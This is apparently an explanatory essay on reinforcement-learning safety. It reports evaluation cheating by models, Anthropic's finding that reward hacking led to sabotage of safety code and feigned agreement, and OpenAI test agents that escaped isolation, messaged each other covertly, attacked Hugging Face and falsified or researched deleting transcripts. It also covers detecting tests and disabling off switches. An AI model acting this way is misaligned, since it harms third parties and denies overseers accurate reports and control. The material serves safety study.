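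As the networks grew, the agents abruptly switched from merging to stopping. Pan and colleagues called such shifts phase transitions. Such shifts make forecasting difficult, because a team that had tested only the smaller agents would have seen journeys get shorter as rewards rose.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a more gradual failure the same year, this time with the learned reward models used in RLHF. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They used both RL and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,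 a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the smaller model's own score can keep rising. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers. Larger reward models raised the peak but did not remove the decline. Because a model stood in for the human judges, the experiment shows the shape of the curves more reliably than the point at which people would begin to see worse answers.

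### Cheating in current tests

Reward hacking now interferes with tests of AI systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, when it counted reward hacking as failure. The estimate rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted reward hacking as success, but the difference was too small to change METR's conclusions about risk.

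The difference was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
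|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also cautions that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published account, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

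### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat can begin to misbehave in ways its training never rewarded. They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL on tasks from Anthropic's own production training that they knew it could cheat on. As expected, the model learned to cheat, and at the same time it became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to feign agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

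Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. The researchers also tried "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

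In the inoculation experiment, the same rewards had different effects under different instructions, which suggests that what a model learns depends on more than the reward. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on human writing associates cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that permission to cheat weakens the association. They chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model the knowledge to exploit them, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct, but not how often it does so in normal training.

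### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), models taking the test, ExploitGym, have to demonstrate attacks on known software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

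Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board that agents had created, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

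Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The benchmark's developers had included such tasks by mistake. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But after reading about the benchmark, they concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

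OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to find solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also reports that assumptions about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack after they had the answers.

The inference about motive relies on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which have gaps as evidence. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read unaided, so they used AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. Even so, the record shows that some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

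Human supervisors were slow to understand what was happening. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board during training, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring first raised an alarm on 19 July.

### How much came from training on reward?

OpenAI says that behaviour reinforced during RL "may have contributed" to what happened in the test. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased over the run. One would expect these changes from the policy-gradient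 rule.

Training on reward cannot be the whole explanation. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold, without any new training, if the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The agents in the incident also had impossible tasks and very large allowances for reasoning, and they influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another posted a message telling it to go ahead.

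Separating these causes would require comparing models trained with and without RL under the same test conditions, and neither report includes such a comparison. The outside investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the evidence about RL comes from OpenAI alone. Reward plausibly taught the model to look for shortcuts and persist, whether or not that amounts to wanting reward. The test conditions then gave it a reason to keep looking and the opportunity to do harm.

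### Can better rewards and graders solve the problem?

A better reward may fix one of these failures without preventing others. Rewarding the boat for progress would probably have stopped it circling. In 2016, OpenAI suggested teaching agents from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and learning a common-sense reward from many similar games. Developers now routinely use human feedback in RLHF, but the learned reward has errors of its own that the policy can exploit, as the experiment by Gao and colleagues illustrates.

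Some newer methods limit the damage without requiring a perfect reward. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) recommends that an agent pursue the proxy reward while staying close to a reference behaviour, and reports that this outperformed existing methods in realistic RL tasks. The reference behaviour must already be acceptable, and staying close to it may prevent the agent from discovering a much better one.

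*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy reward. One of its proofs rules out reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it, but only between two policies: the reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The proof may not cover an agent that has not finished training, because its policy may be neither of these.

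Results from the largest developers are less encouraging. OpenAI says it had invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacks before July 2026, yet it observed more complex hacks as its models became more capable. Since the incident, it has paused some training and is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task. These graders also reward an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a fault seen in the test, where agents seldom gave up on impossible tasks, but OpenAI's August account includes no measurements of how well the new graders work.

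A stricter grader can also encourage concealment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents extensively researched how to alter or delete them.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model cheated much less, it might have really improved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that outsiders could not determine which from a conventional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

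## Does good behaviour in tests carry over to new conditions?

METR is concerned that a model might learn to hide its cheating from testers. But an agent can also pass its tests and then fail in use without hiding anything. This can happen even when its designers wrote a correct reward and the agent earned it throughout training as they intended. The failure appears only when conditions change and two goals that used to require the same actions now require different ones.

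### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The rest of the level changed from game to game, so the agent could not succeed by memorising moves.

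For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same. In training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned identical rewards, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two its designers wanted.

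Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent collected the coin in about 59 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at staying alive. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting the agent keep learning in the test levels without reward. This works only if designers have access to the new conditions before the agent's behaviour in them matters.

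Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect. The estimate was highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, away from the place where the estimate was highest. An engineer who had inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

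### A wrong goal, a lost skill or a wrong reward

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. During training, the agent learned to follow a bot that knew the correct order.

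Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe each one. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that is stuck or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, so the agent scored far lower when it skilfully followed the anti-expert than when it got stuck.

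Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe a system's behaviour, whether or not the system wants anything or represents a goal internally. They require that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal.

| Failure | Skill in the new conditions | Score on the designers' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | Lost | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Kept | High in training, low in the new conditions |
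| Reward hacking | Kept | High, although the result is not what the designers wanted |

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the CoinRun agent had the right reward. Its reward falls when the coin moves, but a team would notice this only if it kept computing the reward during use.

Making an agent more capable may not help its good behaviour carry over to new conditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. Improving this model would reduce the agent's mistakes, but the agent would also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

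A model can also learn the wrong rule without being trained on reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums, each with exactly two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for missing numbers" and "ask a question before answering", and the model followed the second rule.

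### How varied does training have to be?

If training never separates two goals, the obvious solution is to add situations that do. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. The length of training games can also matter. In another of Shah's experiments, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. In games of 200 steps, agents trained on 25-step games kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, while those trained on 100-step games switched to apples.

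The 2 per cent figure does not hold for every task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where a dish usually marked the cheese, about 1 per cent was enough.

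Rare exceptions can fail to correct the agent. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore leave the wrong goal in place, even though the training curve looks excellent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable return there and the policy's own:

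$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\theta) - J(\pi,\theta)$$

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent to practise on. A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps supplying mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. Designers do not have to guess in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. The researchers prove that if an agent can see which level it is in, and training brings its worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in any mix of the available levels.

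Existing methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested worked when 1 per cent of mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training failed at that proportion. The strongest version worked in all three test environments even when such levels made up one in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible return, which designers seldom have. In a harder task with keys and chests, ordinary training did better than one of the regret-based methods, because the program's estimate of the best possible return was wrong. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing situations and a reward that remains correct in them.

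Recent work on forecasting these failures is more encouraging. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with another object. The researchers offered each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 pairings that it had never met in training. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

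$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

When one object scores 1 point higher than another, the agent should therefore choose it in 73 per cent of cases. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest, whereas random guesses would be right about half the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training often remained after the second.

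The researchers had to observe each agent in the new conditions to obtain those scores. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, and report that it was accurate even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. However, they knew that shape and colour were the features that mattered in these mazes, and nobody has a full list of the features that matter for an agent working in a city.

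### Opponents who search for weaknesses

An opponent can look for the conditions in which an agent performs worst, which rarely arise by chance. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to defeat one particular agent, the victim, whose own policy stays fixed. The attacker can only act in the shared environment, as any other player could, and cannot alter the victim's sensors or software.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against one another. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. An adversarial blocker, trained specifically to beat this runner, stopped it in 86 per cent. This blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner's movements became uncoordinated.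 It had trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner, which went on to beat the adversarial blocker in 99 per cent of games. This shows that the attack worked through what the runner observed, not through physical obstruction. Hiding the position did not help against every opponent, since an ordinary blocker now won 78 per cent of games. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the attack's success. When the researchers trained the runner further against its attacker, it learned to cope, but they then searched again and found a new attacker that beat it by getting in its way.

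KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, is far stronger than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found exploitable weaknesses in it, which they reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their first attacking program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

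They repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version playing with 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far the program searches ahead. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

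KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that defence and two of their own. In one, the attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

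| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second attacker | 512 | 81% |
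| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and several attacks took more computation to train. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little computation, so training it on enough different attacks might eventually protect it against all of them. But nearly all the successful attacks in the table were variations on capturing a ring, a trick that people can explain to a beginner, and each time the program learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea.

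Developers can also overstate robustness by testing against too few attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of six defended agents against 432 attackers with different training settings, while some earlier studies had used as few as 30 attackers. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others, so developers have to search for strong attackers separately for each defence.

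### When an enemy chooses the conditions

An enemy in war can repeat any situation that makes a drone fail, just as a chess player can steer for a position that the program handles badly. If a drone failed only when it saw a pattern of parked vehicles that occurs by chance once in 10,000 missions, the failure would barely affect its test record, but an enemy who learned the pattern could use it every time.

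The attackers in these studies could query a copy of the victim as often as they liked. An enemy might obtain a copy by capturing a drone or stealing its software. Freezing a policy after testing makes a system more predictable in other respects, but it also gives the attacker a target that does not change. An attacker does not always need a copy. A Go expert on Wang's team studied records of the attack and then used it to win over 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program run by someone else. The automated attacker, however, won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other Go programs it had not trained on. These results come from games and simulators, so they show that such weaknesses can exist in very capable agents, but not how easily an enemy could find them in a weapon.

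An enemy can also interfere with what an agent perceives. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used two small grid worlds to study this problem, which they illustrate with a drone scouting a hostile compound. Their agents succeeded every time with accurate information, but when the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the reports that told the agents what was happening around them, the success rate fell to 61 per cent in one of the worlds.

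In the other world, the success rate fell only to 97 per cent, but in every failure the agent went to the wrong target. One false report at the start could lock an agent into the wrong task, even if all later reports were correct. The corruption was random, so it seldom affected the start, but an enemy who knew the system could aim for it. An enemy might therefore do more harm in this world, despite its lower failure rate.

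### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, testers set this probability to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

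For 300 trials, this gives the limit of about 1 per cent mentioned earlier. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The system's failure rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would allow in 10,000 uses |
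|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the first limit to about 1.6 per cent. The limit rises much more if the trials are not independent. If a team runs 30 trials at each of ten sites, and success depends entirely on the site, it has in effect run ten trials, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

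The calculation also assumes that use resembles the test. A policy might fail half the time in fog and never in clear air. If one trial in 1,000 takes place in fog, the policy has an 86 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it is then used where one day in five is foggy, it will fail in a tenth of its missions. The CoinRun agent could have passed a million tests with the coin at the end of the level, and they would not have shown how it behaves when the coin is elsewhere. The patched KataGo's 1,000 straight wins supported an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on its failure rate, but only against the old attacker. It lost every game to the next attacker when it played without search.

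More trials of the same kind cannot close this gap. Testers have to argue that their trials cover the differences that matter, using what they know about the system and the place where it will work. Engineers need the same argument when they move a flight policy from a simulator to an aircraft, as do lawyers when they rely on test results in a weapons review. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) criticise a 2024 draft text from United Nations talks for trusting testing too much. They imagine a surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys instead. They offer no data on how likely this is, but tests without convoys would not reveal it.

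### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent might behave differently when it is being tested. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that agents which plan over long periods, including those trained by RL, have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. They conclude that testing is unlikely to uncover these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

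An agent with this incentive gains nothing by misbehaving before it has a real opportunity, so a safe agent and a dangerous one would both behave well in a test that offers none. A test that does offer a real opportunity is itself dangerous. Testers can offer a fake one instead, but this avoids the problem only as long as the agent cannot tell that it is fake.

Current language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that they were being tested and took extensive steps to find out how the test would be scored. A model may mention tests simply because its training text discusses them, or recognise a test without writing that down. It may also recognise a test without behaving differently because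 of it. But once a model can distinguish tests from real use, testers can no longer assume that its behaviour in a test is a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

One objection to the proposal is that a trained agent may not pursue long-term reward. Cohen expects a capable agent to plan for it, but the CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins and learned to run to the right instead. An agent trained on long-term reward might likewise learn a narrower or more harmless habit. This weakens the prediction of deception more than it strengthens the case for testing, since nobody knew which goal the CoinRun agent had learned until researchers moved the coin.

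Regulators would also have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable", probably by testing their abilities, and an agent that can recognise a test could deliberately do badly. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences may be easier to observe than an agent's intentions, but regulating agents this way does not refute the claim that testing will miss dangerous tendencies.

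Another objection is that tests still find serious faults in the most capable agents available. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating openly, and OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation in July 2026. Cohen and colleagues could reply that their claim is about more capable agents than these, and that the July test exposed the danger only because the agents escaped from the test and did the damage.

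## Would an agent trained on reward let people stop or correct it?

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator. According to the organisers' summary of the talk, quoted in Willison (2023), the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had "reinforced" destroying the sites as the preferred option, so the drone treated the human's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

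The Air Force denied that any such test had taken place. In a statement on 2 June, its spokesperson called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Navy Times, 2023). The same day, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, published a correction on its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" (quoted in Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). In a longer version of the statement, carried by Mezha.Media, the Society attributed the thought experiment to people outside the military and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment", though he added that the outcome was plausible.

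The story therefore isn't evidence of how any drone has behaved. But the incentive it describes is worth analyzing because it applies to any agent rewarded for something people may want to stop.

### When does avoiding a veto pay?

Suppose a strike earns the drone 10 points, a vetoed strike earns nothing, and the operator vetoes 40 per cent of strikes. An obedient drone earns an average of 6 points for each strike it plans, and a drone that always avoids the veto earns 10. Avoiding the veto therefore increases the drone's total reward whenever doing so loses it less than 4 points per planned strike.

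A drone trained on reward would evade an operator's veto only if it can affect the veto, for example by flying out of radio range, has learned that this lets it strike, and loses no reward for doing so. A drone that never left radio range in training could not have learned there that leaving increases its reward. Nor could it learn to attack its operator in a simulator that doesn't include the operator as a possible target. However, an agent that plans with a model of the world might work out the advantage of such actions without having tried them.

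Designers can change the rewards, but it is easy to get them wrong. A penalty of 20 points for evading the veto is too small if monitoring catches only one case in ten, because the average penalty is then 2 points. Alternatively, designers could give the drone 10 points for each vetoed strike. The drone would then gain nothing by avoiding the veto, but it would also have no reason to choose targets that the operator would approve. If they gave it 12 points, it would score highest by proposing strikes that the operator was sure to refuse.

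### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

An operator's interventions can distort what an agent learns even when the reward is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it inside. Outdoor work then earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

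Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. If $I(s)$ is 1 when a stop signal arrives and 0 otherwise, the agent acts according to

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left(1-\theta I(s)\right)\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, such as "stop moving", $\pi$ is the policy the agent is learning, and $\theta$ is the probability that a stop signal takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if, as $\theta$ rises to 1, $\pi$ still approaches the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

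The probability $\theta$ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop in the same place never discovers what lies beyond it, so an agent still learning must sometimes ignore the stop button. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is $\theta = 1 - c/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of stop signals after a million steps. A smaller $c$ reduces this figure but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

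Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning computes its target from the best action available in the next state $s'$, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there. Suppose a robot gets no immediate reward for entering a corridor, where an operator stops it half the time. Continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning's target is always 9. Sarsa's is 9 when the robot continues and 0 when the operator stops it, or 4.5 on average. If another route is worth 6, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the corridor where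 the operator stops it, but the Q-learning robot keeps using it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and report that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The difference is that Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) puts policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train language models, in the same group as Sarsa.

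Leike and colleagues also tested two agents on a small grid. A robot earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. To get there, it had to cross a tile that had a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the run, so a stopped run scored about −100. A button off the direct route disabled the stopping mechanism. An on-policy agent called A2C learned to press the button, while an off-policy agent called Rainbow ignored it. A2C's detour changed the plotted results by only 4 points, so a team that watched only the scores could easily have missed it.

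Rainbow's indifference depended on how its code handled overridden moves. When the mechanism overrode the robot, Rainbow had to learn from the move that the mechanism forced, not the one the agent had chosen. Otherwise it would have learned that moving toward the goal does not get it there. In groups of agents, interruptions may also change the joint policy that the agents learn, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

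The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other and keeps trying every action in every state. Neither is possible for a drone that can crash. Safe interruptibility also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so an agent could still disable its off switch for another reason, such as the switch being in its way.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

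Q-learning is safe in this sense because it disregards the operator's interventions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that learns from them. The robot is designed to maximise a human's utility but has incomplete information about what the human values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

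Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows the action's value, the human allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If $U$ is the action's value, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

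$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 8. The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

The result can fail when the human makes mistakes. If the human misjudges good and bad actions equally often, with probability $e$, deferring in this example is worth 6 − 14$e$, so it is better than switching off unless the human is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. For a more confident robot, deferring stops being the best option at a much lower error rate.

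| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −20 | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If the robot is certain about what people want, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake, even though the robot itself could be wrong. Sometimes people would want it not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

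The robot also has no incentive to defer if it treats the human's decision as random. The expected value of deferring is then a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. Hamilton's imaginary drone is in a similar position because its reward counts every strike as a success. A veto therefore gives it no information about the value of a strike and only lowers its score.

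Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The game lasts for one decision, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but also makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. Designers would also have to build this uncertainty in, because an ordinary RL agent has no reason to doubt the reward it trains on.

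### Do most goals favour staying on?

The drone's incentive came from one particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* whether avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most possible rewards.

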